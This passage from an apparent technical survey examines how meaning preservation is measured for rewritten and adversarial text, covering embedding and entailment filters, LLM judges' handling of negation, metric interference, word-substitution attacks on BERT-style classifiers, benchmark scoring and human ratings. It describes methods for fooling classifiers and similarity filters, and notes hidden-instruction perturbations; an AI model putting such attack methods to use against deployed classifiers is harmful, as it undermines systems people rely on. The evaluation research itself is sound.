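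*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares entailment directly with embeddings on 100 rewritten chatbot answers. Annotators judged whether each rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The entailment test had a precision of 90.0%, compared with 88.3% for a filter that accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The paper concludes that entailment is the more reliable signal. Its percentages correspond to the following counts.

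| Filter | Accepted | Faithful among those accepted | Faithful but rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 60 | 54 | 21 | 73% |
| Cosine above 0.8 | 60 | 53 | 22 | 71% |
| No filter | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75% |

The two filters differ by one answer among those they accepted, which is far too little to rank them. Both raise precision well above the 75% that comes from accepting every rewrite, but both also discard more than a quarter of the faithful ones. The reason to prefer entailment is its handling of negation and omissions, and this comparison adds almost no further support.

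### Judge models

Judge models lower their similarity scores for negation much more than encoders do, but their scales differ widely. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in passages from Wikipedia by inserting "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" and "or". They then asked seven language models to score the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for a negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model penalised negation most and the swap of "and" and "or" least.

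The score depends heavily on passage length. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. A filter with a threshold of 90 would therefore accept nearly all of these changed passages with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and reject most of them with GPT-4o. The high scores are defensible because most of the passage is the same, but a score for overall similarity is no use if the negated sentence reports a patient's allergy.

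The surrounding text also affected scores, which were generally higher when the other sentences came from an unrelated article. This is probably because the changed sentence then contradicted nothing around it. GPT-4o and Gemma also penalised a negation about five or six points more, on average, when it came early in the passage.

Aksoy and colleagues varied the scoring instructions for Gemma. Negated passages averaged 81 with their usual prompt, which describes four bands of scores, and 91 without the bands. A stricter scale, which reserves the top band for "completely equivalent" texts, lowered the average to 64. Even on this scale, Gemma put 75% of the passages with a swapped "and" or "or" in the top band, though a lawyer would not consider them equivalent to the originals.

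One prompt replaced the judgement with a calculation. Gemma listed the facts in each passage as short triples of subject, relation and object, and a program measured how many triples matched exactly. Identical passages scored only 58 on average because Gemma extracted different triples each time. Under the other prompts, identical passages scored 100 more than 99% of the time. Comparing each text with itself takes little effort and would expose such a fault.

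All these negations used the word "not", so the judges may have reacted to the word rather than to the reversed meaning. More varied negations are harder to judge. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether negated quiz questions negated the whole original question. The model agreed with human checkers 77% of the time. Of the questions it rejected for failing this check, 84% used "never", which can add a claim about time that "not" would not.

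### Filter, reward and final score

A researcher can use the same metric to filter candidates during the search, to reward a generator during training, and to score the final rewrites in support of a published claim that they kept their meaning. Using the metric as a filter or reward makes the final score unreliable, because both uses select for text that the metric overrates.

Suppose that 20 candidate rewrites all have a true fidelity of 0.80, and that a metric's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring candidate will get about 0.89 on average, so a researcher who reports that score will overstate its fidelity by about 0.09. Scoring the chosen rewrite with a second metric, whose errors are independent of the first's, would give 0.80 on average.

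*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect in translation and calls it metric interference. The researchers had a model produce 20 translations of each text, then used a metric to pick the one most similar on average to the others. The table gives results for English to Chinese. COMET is another learned metric, and the baseline builds one translation by taking the most probable next word at each step.

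| Choice of translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Best by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Best by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Scores on each learned metric improve clearly when that metric selects the translations, and decline slightly when the other one does. chrF falls by about four points in both cases. This does not prove the translations got worse, since chrF also penalises good rewording, but an improvement can't be established from the metric that selected them. The same pattern appears with judge models. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

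Reporting a different metric from the one used for selection helps only if the two make different errors. Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations and found that choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly. For the same change in chrF, COMET scores were higher than they were between systems that no metric had influenced. BLEURT and COMET have similar designs and training data, so they share some errors. Two sentence encoders probably do too, so reporting the cosine from one is not an independent check on an attack that filters with the other.

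The effect was milder when Pombal and colleagues used a metric only to select training data. Metrics were still biased towards systems trained on data they had selected, but most metrics, including BLEU and chrF, scored these systems higher than those trained on a random sample. A metric used as a generator's reward can do more damage because the generator keeps adjusting to whatever scores well, as the endings of the film reviews in Roth and colleagues' study showed.

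*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes better precautions by using one metric only to choose translations, reporting five others, and adding human evaluation for English to Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as the selection metric, so its scores deserve less weight than the BLEU scores or human ratings.

### An attack on the similarity model

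Morris's false successes, the second-order adversarial examples described earlier, come from errors in the similarity model. Morris (2020) also searched for such errors directly. The attack replaces words with their opposites from WordNet, using a language model to filter out those that are improbable in context. It succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity score stays above the threshold. In one example, it changes a review's statement that a film "may please those who love" loud pop songs to "may displease those who hate" them, and changes the "young" science fiction fans who walk out to "old" ones.

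For comparison, an ordinary attack tried to fool a classifier by replacing words with WordNet synonyms, using the same similarity model as a filter. In Morris's plot of real against false errors, described earlier, this attack's successes count as the real errors and the reversed texts as the false ones. The area under the curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is higher for a better filter.

The Universal Sentence Encoder beat BERTScore for all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. For BERT classifiers, its areas were 0.730 against BERTScore's 0.590 on sentence pairs, 0.423 against 0.290 on one set of film reviews, and 0.383 against 0.382 on another. This was surprising because BERTScore agreed better with people's judgments of translation quality. A metric can rank ordinary translations well and still be a weak filter against text found by searching for the metric's errors.

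Morris found ordinary successes more than twice as often as reversed texts and suggests that most adversarial examples may therefore be real. This is too optimistic, because the ordinary attack took its synonyms from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee later found that at most about a fifth of such swaps had the right sense. Many of the ordinary successes were therefore probably false. The reversed texts have a smaller problem, since two reversals can partly cancel out. For example, a film that displeases people who hate pop songs may well please those who love them.

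### The Semantics-Preserving Encoder

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that encoders place opposites close together because they learn from context. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90.

Their Semantics-Preserving Encoder learns from labelled data instead. It consists of seven small classifiers for tasks such as sentiment, emotion and entailment. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and kept the seven that worked best together on 400 sentence pairs that people had already judged. Each turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the encoder averages the seven lists. Two sentences pass if the cosine between their averages is above 0.95. The pair with "good" and "bad" scores 0.63.

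They claim a "real" attack success rate 1.2 to 5.1 times better than with existing encoders. To measure this rate, five annotators fluent in English compared successful rewrites with their originals, ignoring typos and grammar. The annotators rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that the meanings were similar, and a rewrite counted as a real success if its average rating was at least 2.5. Each estimate is based on at most 100 pairs. This report calls the real success rate the valid success rate. The table gives it for TextFooler with each filter, with attack success rates in brackets.

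| Texts | New encoder | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 30.7% (68.3%) | 20.4% (75.4%) | 18.6% (64.2%) |
| Hate speech | 45.9% (65.6%) | 27.0% (69.1%) | 37.5% (65.8%) |
| Film reviews | 61.4% (89.0%) | 41.5% (96.4%) | 38.9% (92.7%) |
| Yelp reviews | 36.7% (87.4%) | 7.2% (90.5%) | 7.2% (89.8%) |

Compared with BERTScore, the improvement was 5.1 times on Yelp reviews and 1.2 times on hate speech. On Yelp, readers accepted about 42% of the successes with the new encoder and 8% with either of the others, a large difference even for samples of 100. But one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews, so on those texts the filter partly checks whether a second sentiment classifier reacts to the change. This is a reasonable test of the label, but it needs labelled data for the task. The improvement of 1.2 to 1.7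 times on hate speech and offensive tweets is the better guide to a new task, because none of the classifiers was trained on those kinds of text.

The comparison also uses only one setting of each filter in each attack. With the stricter attack TFAdjusted, the Universal Sentence Encoder let through so few examples that Herel and colleagues could not estimate its real success rate on three of the four datasets. A looser threshold might have done better. Plotting valid success over a range of thresholds, much as Morris does, would show whether a filter does better because of its encoder or its threshold.

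### What a defensible evaluation would report

A paper that introduces an attack or augmentation method should name the exact model behind each metric, its version, its threshold and, for a judge, the full prompt. Aksoy and colleagues' results show that a change in any of these can reverse what the filter accepts. The paper should also state whether the metric compares whole texts or a window, and whether it compares each rewrite with the original or with the previous version.

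A similarity of 0.93 is hard to interpret without scores for similar texts whose meaning is known to be preserved or changed. A short table could give separate averages for identical texts, good paraphrases written by people, and texts altered by inserting "not", changing a number, changing a name, or swapping two words. If the texts with an inserted "not" average 0.95, readers will see that 0.93 is weak evidence of preserved meaning. These controls should be about as long as the real texts.

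The final score should come from a different kind of metric than the one used in the search. If an encoder selected the rewrites, entailment is a sensible check, as long as no entailment model was also used in the selection. Entailment scores still cannot replace human readers, who should not know which method produced each rewrite.

Readers need to check random samples of both the rewrites a filter accepted and those it rejected. Suppose a filter accepts 800 rewrites and rejects 200, and readers check 100 from each group. They approve 95 of the accepted rewrites and 60 of the rejected ones. The filter's precision is then about 95%, and it kept about 760 of the 880 faithful rewrites, or 86%. Without the filter, 88% of the rewrites would have been faithful. Authors should also report the sample size, because 95 approvals out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

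For an attack, the accepted sample has to come from the successful rewrites, because precision on ordinary paraphrases, such as the clinical study's 99%, does not apply to text selected for changing a classifier's answer. The report should give the attack success rate and the valid success rate with the same denominator. It also needs a measure of variation, because a program that returned every text unchanged would pass all of these fidelity checks.

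## Measuring variation together with preserved meaning

A measure of variation can compare a rewrite with its original or compare several rewrites with each other. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

### Distance from the original

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, divide edit distance by the length of the longer text, so a copy gets 0 and the maximum is 1. When distance and length are counted in words, the negation of the polar bear headline has a distance of 1/8 (0.125), because it adds one word and is eight words long. The paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" replaces two words and adds one, so its distance is 3/8 (0.375).

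*ParaFusion* (2024), a paraphrase dataset written with the help of language models, uses one minus BLEU, among other measures. One minus BLEU is 0.5 for the negation and 1 for the paraphrase. *ParaFusion* calls this score "lexical diversity", but it measures only how far each paraphrase is from its source.

### Variety among rewrites

Distinct-n is the number of different runs of n words in a set, divided by the total number of runs. With n = 1 it is the type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary breadth. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU of each rewrite against the others, so a high value means repetition. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) averages 1 − Δ(y, y′) over all pairs of rewrites, where Δ is their overlap in words or in grammatical structure.

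The table applies these measures to three invented sets of rewrites of "I would gladly watch this film again". Self-BLEU here uses only single words and two-word runs because the sentences are short. Pairwise difference is one minus the share of a pair's vocabulary that both sentences use.

| Rewrites | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would gladly watch it again"; "I would happily watch it again"; "I would cheerfully watch it again" | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
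| "I would gladly watch it again"; "It deserves a second viewing"; "Seeing it once more would please me" | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 |
| "I would gladly watch it again"; "The ending ruined everything else"; "My brother slept through most of it" | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The third set does at least as well as the others on every measure, although two of its three sentences no longer praise the film. In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah likewise criticise self-BLEU for ignoring text quality. *D-PAGE* (2018) adds that distinct-n favours rare runs of words, which often come with grammatical errors. The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words recur, so comparisons are fair only between sets of similar size.

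Spread in embedding space is the average distance between the embeddings of the rewrites. If three rewrites have the embeddings (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distances are 5, 5 and 10, and the spread is about 6.7. An encoder that captured only meaning would give the second set in the table a spread of almost zero and the third a large one. For rewrites of a single text, a large spread is therefore more likely to indicate drift than useful variation. Spread makes more sense as a measure for a whole dataset, which should cover many subjects.

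### iBLEU and BERT-iBLEU

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed iBLEU to tune a pair of translation systems that paraphrase by back-translation. Shen and colleagues give a later form:

iBLEU = BLEU(rewrite, reference) − α × BLEU(rewrite, original)

The reference is a known good paraphrase, and α sets the penalty for copying. The researcher chooses α, and that choice can change which output ranks higher. Suppose a copy of the original has a BLEU of 0.40 with the reference, while a good paraphrase that uses different words has 0.15 with the reference and 0.10 with the original. With α at 0.2, the copy scores higher, 0.20 to 0.13. With α at 0.3, the paraphrase scores higher, 0.12 to 0.10.

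BERT-iBLEU, from Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, needs no reference:

BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) / (β / BERTScore + 1 / (1 − self-BLEU))

Here "self-BLEU" means the BLEU between a rewrite and its original. The term can also mean the BLEU between rewrites in a set, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of similarity and difference, so the score is low if either is close to zero. An exact copy scores 0 because it has no difference from the original. Niu and colleagues set β to 4, which gives similarity four times the weight of difference.

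When people chose the better of two paraphrases, BERT-iBLEU matched their choice 68.9% of the time and iBLEU 39.4%. They judged overall quality, so these results don't show whether BERT-iBLEU detects a change in meaning. Niu and colleagues also used BERT-iBLEU to rank candidates while building their paraphraser, which makes it a poor choice for comparing the finished paraphraser with other systems.

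### ParaScore

Shen and colleagues suspected that people stop caring about extra variation once a paraphrase is different enough. In one of their examples, the original sentence describes natural language processing as "a potential research field". A version that changed one word had a distance of 0.21 from the original and a human score of 0.4 out of 1. Two freer versions had distances of 0.53 and 0.79, and both scored 1.

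They tested this on English tweets and Chinese sentences by comparing pairs of paraphrases of the same text that were about equally similar to it in meaning. When at least one paraphrase in a pair had a distance of 0.35 or less, the difference in distance correlated with the difference in human scores at 0.64 for English and 0.66 for Chinese. When both distances were above 0.35, the correlation was about 0.02 in each language.

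ParaScore therefore stops giving credit for distance at 0.35. In the version without a reference, the score is

ParaScore = BERTScore + ω × D

where D is 0.35 if the edit distance d is above 0.35, and otherwise d × 1.35/0.35 − 1. A copy has a D of −1. The weight ω sets how much variation matters. The full version compares the rewrite with both the original and a reference, and uses the higher similarity.

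The next table applies both scores to the polar bear headline. The BERTScores are invented, and ω is set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Rewrite | BERTScore | BLEU with original | Edit distance | BERT-iBLEU | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Negation | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

BERT-iBLEU rejects the copy but ranks the negation slightly above the paraphrase. ParaScore ranks the paraphrase last. Raising ω above about 0.22 would rank the paraphrase first, but only because the negation stays close to the original wording. A negation that also reworded the headline would avoid the penalty for similar wording, since both formulas measure meaning only through BERTScore.

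On the original test data, the variation term made almost no difference. ParaScore without a reference correlated with human scores at 0.492 on the tweets, compared with 0.491 for BERTScore alone. On the Chinese data, the figures were 0.398 and 0.397. The full version reached 0.522 on the tweets and 0.492 on the Chinese data, so its improvement came from adding the reference.

The variation term helped only after Shen and colleagues added copies of the inputs as candidates and assigned them a human score of 0. On the tweets, the correlation then stayed at 0.496 for ParaScore without a reference but fell to 0.316 for BERTScore. This shows that the term catches copies, as intended. BERT-iBLEU's rank correlation also fell, from 0.485 to 0.416, although a score that ranks exact copies last should have improved on this test. The implementation may not have given copies the 0 that the formula requires.

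### BODEGA

BODEGA is a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). It has no similarity threshold, because there is no easy way to choose one that guarantees the label still applies. Each attacked text instead gets the score

BODEGA score = success × semantic score × character score

Success is 1 if the classifier's output changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score is BLEURT-20, averaged over matching sentences. The character score is one minus the ratio of the character edit distance to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall result is the average over all the texts, including those where the attack failed.

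BODEGA's character score rewards closeness to the original, unlike the paraphrase scores, which reward distance. Changing "gladly" to "never" in the 66-character film review takes six character edits, so the character score is 0.91. If the BLEURT score is 0.70 and the classifier's answer changes, the overall score is 0.64. A faithful paraphrase with a better semantic score of 0.80 but a character score of 0.30 gets only 0.24. Favoring small edits suits an attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed, for example by replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol, but BODEGA would be a poor guide to choosing augmented text.

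The benchmark includes Iyyer and colleagues' network, which paraphrases whole sentences. On propaganda detection, it changed the classifiers' answers for 54% of sentences but had an overall BODEGA score of only 0.11. Its average semantic score (0.38) was even lower than its average character score (0.48), so the penalty for changing characters does not fully explain the low overall score.

Attacks with different faults can also get almost the same total. On news articles from partisan and mainstream sources, PWWS scored 0.37 and BAE 0.36. PWWS changed the answer for 79% of articles with an average semantic score of 0.48, while BAE changed it for 60% with a score of 0.61. Someone who cares about preserved meaning would prefer BAE, even though PWWS has the higher total.

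The benchmark paper includes a check of the 20 highest-scoring texts in each of four tasks, all generated by BERT-Attack against the weakest classifier. In 14 of the 80 texts, or 17.5%, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were threads of social media posts about rumours, and five came from fact-checking, where the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim.

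In one of those five, *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film according to the evidence, and the attack changed "1986" in the claim to "1987". Changing one character in a text of more than 200 gives a character score above 0.99, and a wrong number barely changes the BLEURT-20 score. The classifier's new answer was correct, but the attack received one of the highest scores in the task.

Thompson and Post recommend treating variation and similarity of meaning separately. A researcher can adjust a paraphraser's penalty for reusing the input's words until its output varies as much as an older method's, and then compare only how well each preserves meaning. Neither method can then score better by copying more, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a weight for combining the two measures.

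### The perturber study

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, keeps the two measurements separate in a test of 68 kinds of perturbation, or small edit, from 11 families. The families range from doubled spaces, typos and look-alike letters to paraphrases written by a language model. The software applies one perturbation at a time so that different studies can use exactly the same edit.

Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning, with three samples per pair. Tran also measured normalised edit distance, because approval of unchanged text would not show that rewrites preserve meaning. The median distance was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

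Tran considered using cosine similarity between embeddings as the second measure, but its rank correlation with the judge's same-meaning rate was 0.57, so it would largely have repeated the judge's verdict. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37. Tran describes this as nearly independent, which is an overstatement because the judge rejected larger edits more often. Edit distance is still the better second measure because it directly measures how much the surface text changed.

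Most of the perturbations are "in scope", meaning changes that a real user might make without altering the message. These had an average same-meaning rate of 0.67. Perturbations that change the content, for example by inserting hidden instructions, served as a control and averaged 0.15. The judge can therefore detect an added instruction, but the control does not test whether it would detect a changed number or a missing condition.

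| Family | Same-meaning rate or result |
|---|---|
| Formatting, normalisation (such as quotation marks and abbreviations) and padding | 1.00 |
| Word-level edits | 0.74 |
| Character edits | low |
| Added context, such as an emotional plea | low |
| Changes to the structure of data schemas | low, from one or two suitable inputs |

The perfect scores come from edits that are unlikely to change the meaning. Tran says the low rate for character edits is by design, since they disturb the surface of the text while a reader still recovers the same meaning. But if readers do recover it, the judge is wrong to reject these edits, and its rejections don't show that it discriminates well. All the pairs come from only six input texts, so Tran presents the rates as a demonstration of the method and not as a ranking of perturbations. The check also exposed two faults in the software, which Tran corrected.

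One entry in the paper's table of examples looks like a plain error. The input "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labelled the meaning unchanged. The end of the new question is missing because the table shortens its strings for display. The catalogue defines this perturbation as reordering or inverting the framing of a task while keeping the task and the answer. But a "Why did" question normally asks for a reason, so it would need an unusual ending for the answer to be "Paris". There is good reason to doubt the verdict, though only the full question could settle it.

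Tran also previews a separate experiment on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, which altered the questions but not the answer options. Realistic typos lowered average accuracy by 2.30 percentage points, and swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", lowered it by 0.85. The 0.85-point drop leaves out much of the swaps' effect, because they changed about fifty answers on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

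### Scores for whole datasets

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a new dataset with a reference dataset instead of comparing individual rewrites with their originals. They turn both datasets into embeddings and calculate three distances:

- N is the average distance from each new item to the nearest reference item.
- W is the optimal transport cost, the smallest average distance that the new items must move to reproduce the reference dataset, including the share of items in each place.
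- κ (kappa) is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference items.

The scores are

fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

Their product is exp(−W / κ). W is never smaller than N, because N matches each item to its nearest neighbour, even if all the items share the same one, while W requires the items to cover the whole reference dataset.

As an invented example, suppose half of the reference items lie at 0 on a line and the other half at 10. Two random reference items are then 5 apart on average, so κ is 5.

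| New dataset | N | W | Fidelity | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| All at 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Half at −5, half at 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The second dataset covers only half of the reference, and the third covers both halves but is far from each. The product of the scores is the same for both datasets, but we can tell which fault each has from the separate scores.

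"Fidelity" here means how closely the text resembles the reference data as a whole, which is different from semantic fidelity. If a program rewrote every positive review as a negative one, the new dataset could still score well, as long as the reference contained plenty of negative reviews. The score therefore can't replace a comparison of each rewrite with its original.

Wang and colleagues first tested the scores on academic papers and Wikipedia articles sorted by topic. They made ten collections of ten topics each and built datasets covering one to ten topics from each collection. The diversity score rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, while fidelity showed a statistically significant trend in only two. They then replaced the reference topics one by one with unrelated ones, such as computer science with physics and art. Fidelity fell as expected, but only by about 0.01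 per topic, so even replacing all ten would lower it by roughly 0.1. A high fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without scores for data known to be off topic.

The second test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A language model wrote new problems based on existing ones, called seeds. The seven resulting datasets were about the same size, but the number of seeds ranged from 0.1% of the training problems, with 999 new versions of each, to 10%, with nine new versions of each. Diversity scores and the accuracy of models trained on the data both rose with the number of seeds.

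The reference for this test was another set of generated problems, with one new version of every training problem. Wang and colleagues chose it because a comparison with the human-written originals would have mixed differences in style with differences in the problems. The scores therefore depend on finding a reference that differs from the new data only in its problems.

The datasets also needed correct answers. A language model solved each new problem, and the researchers had another model repair any problem whose answer was not a positive whole number. They do not describe checking whether the other answers were correct. The fidelity score is unlikely to reveal wrong answers, because a solution ending in 42 would have almost the same embedding as one ending in the correct answer, 48.

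## What human readers say about generated text

Human readers can catch changed words that automatic scores miss, but the results depend on what researchers ask them. A reader who sees only the rewrite can choose a label for it or say whether it looks computer-altered, but needs the original to judge whether the meaning has changed. Most of the texts in these studies come from word-substitution attacks from 2018 to 2021, so the ratings are a poor guide to rewrites by current language models.

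### Nine attacks on short reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-substitution attacks against sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, producing 25,283 adversarial texts. They then had 378 adults rate over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, some altered and some not. About half of the readers were paid crowd workers, and the rest answered advertisements on LinkedIn and university networks.

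Each reader first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. The reader labeled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later the reader saw four other altered reviews next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, on a scale of 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") and 4 ("yes"). The labels and the ratings of meaning therefore apply to different texts, though the same attacks produced the altered ones.

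In the table, IGA and FGA are genetic algorithms, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Thought computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
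| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 | 60.33% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | – | 21.43% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of adversarial texts in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the given label for 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks did not cause all of the disagreement. Suppose that readers misjudge altered and unaltered texts equally often, and let q be the share of altered texts whose correct label has flipped. Then

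0.1122 × (1 − q) + 0.8878 × q = 0.2814

and q is about 0.22. For BAE and CLARE, the same calculation gives 0.43. Another possibility is that many of their rewrites have no clear sentiment, since readers who must choose between two labels would then match the original about half the time. Command of English made little difference. Native speakers gave the original label to 70.7% of the altered texts, and readers with limited English gave it to 72.4%.

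The three attacks that take their substitutes from a masked language model, BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, are all in the lower half of the table. TextFooler did much better, probably because its counter-fitted embeddings rarely offer opposites. Chiang and Lee found that few of its swaps are synonyms, but these readers judged most of its labels still correct. TextFooler's 85.9% does not differ significantly from the figure for unaltered reviews.

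TextFooler's average for preserved meaning was still only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost". A text can keep its label and lose much of its meaning because a positive or negative label records so little of a review's content. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) reprints a review criticizing a film's "predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters". TextFooler turned this into "predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". Readers could not recover the original complaint from the altered wording, but they could easily tell that it was a complaint.

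The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, but readers rated more heavily altered texts as less clear and less faithful in meaning. FGA and IGA have the two highest ratings for preserved meaning, which may be partly because they never changed more than 20% of the words, while the sample for the other attacks went up to 40%.

Readers were also more suspicious of unclear texts. They thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the adversarial texts they found least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they found clearest.

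One finding about grammar probably comes from a mistake in the analysis. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of the texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of those without, which would mean that errors make a text look more human. But readers were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that they saw no errors. If the two answers were swapped, errors made readers more suspicious, as one would expect. A swap would also explain why CLARE apparently has the most texts with errors when readers see only the rewrite, but the fewest added errors when they also see the original.

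### Attacks compared at equal strength

An attack can seem more faithful than another just because it is weaker. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by adjusting six attacks until each reduced a classifier's accuracy to about the same level. Three did badly on automatic measures and tended to produce incoherent text, so crowd workers saw only TextFooler, TYC and HotFlip, which uses the classifier's internal gradients to find the most damaging swap.

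The texts were Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. Accuracy fell from 97% to about 90% at the weaker attack setting and about 70% at the stronger one. Workers judged 50 rewrites for each attack at each setting, except for TextFooler, which had none at the weaker setting. They rated how natural each rewrite was and said whether it was a good paraphrase of the original and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell.

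Only TextFooler produced reasonable paraphrases. Workers rated HotFlip's poorly, although their average BLEU with the originals was 92.6 out of 100 at the weaker setting. At that setting, HotFlip could change only one word, which has little effect on BLEU in a review of about 34 words. But Yelp reviews depend on words such as "awesome" and "awful", so changing one word can reverse a review's sentiment.

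Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment, and that stronger attacks do this more. The HotFlip ratings don't support the second claim, since workers agreed with the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting. This may be because an attack with only one swap succeeds mainly when that swap reverses the sentiment, while an attack with several can combine milder swaps. With 50 texts per setting, the difference could also be due to chance.

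Workers in Xu and colleagues' study found TextFooler's rewrites slightly more natural than unaltered reviews, whereas Dyrmishi's readers found 61.5% of TextFooler's texts suspicious. The amount of editing probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues allowed at most seven changed words, about a fifth of an average review, while many texts in Dyrmishi's sample had twice that share of their words changed.

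Two other studies from 2021 found much higher failure rates. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual word swaps from four attacks, then used a probability calculation to combine the answers. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. This method is strict because each extra swap is another chance for the text to fail.

AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial text for several language tasks, used human annotators to filter the examples its attacks generated. Around 90% of the examples either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators as well as the models. This figure includes ambiguous texts, so it is not comparable with the 28% of texts that Dyrmishi's readers labelled differently. It does show how much a benchmark would have to discard to keep only examples on which people agree.

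### The CheckThat! 2024 contest

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. The official ranking used the BODEGA score, which rewards successful attacks for high BLEURT scores and small character edits. For a second ranking, people checked 100 randomly chosen successful rewrites from each team.

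All of the checked rewrites came from a fact-checking task, in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that had already been trained on adversarial text. Raters saw each rewrite next to its original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the rewrite preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense.

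The next table shows the readers' judgments alongside the automatic scores for the same task and classifier. The last column is attack success multiplied by the share of rewrites that preserved the meaning, which gives a rough valid success rate.

| Team | What it changed | Attack success | BLEURT | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |
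| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | characters and word breaks | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | words | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words, including deletions | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |

The raters gave the lowest ratings to the two teams with the best BODEGA scores and the highest to the team with the worst score. MMU_NLP would be the best team by valid success, but it placed fifth of the six teams in the official ranking across all tasks.

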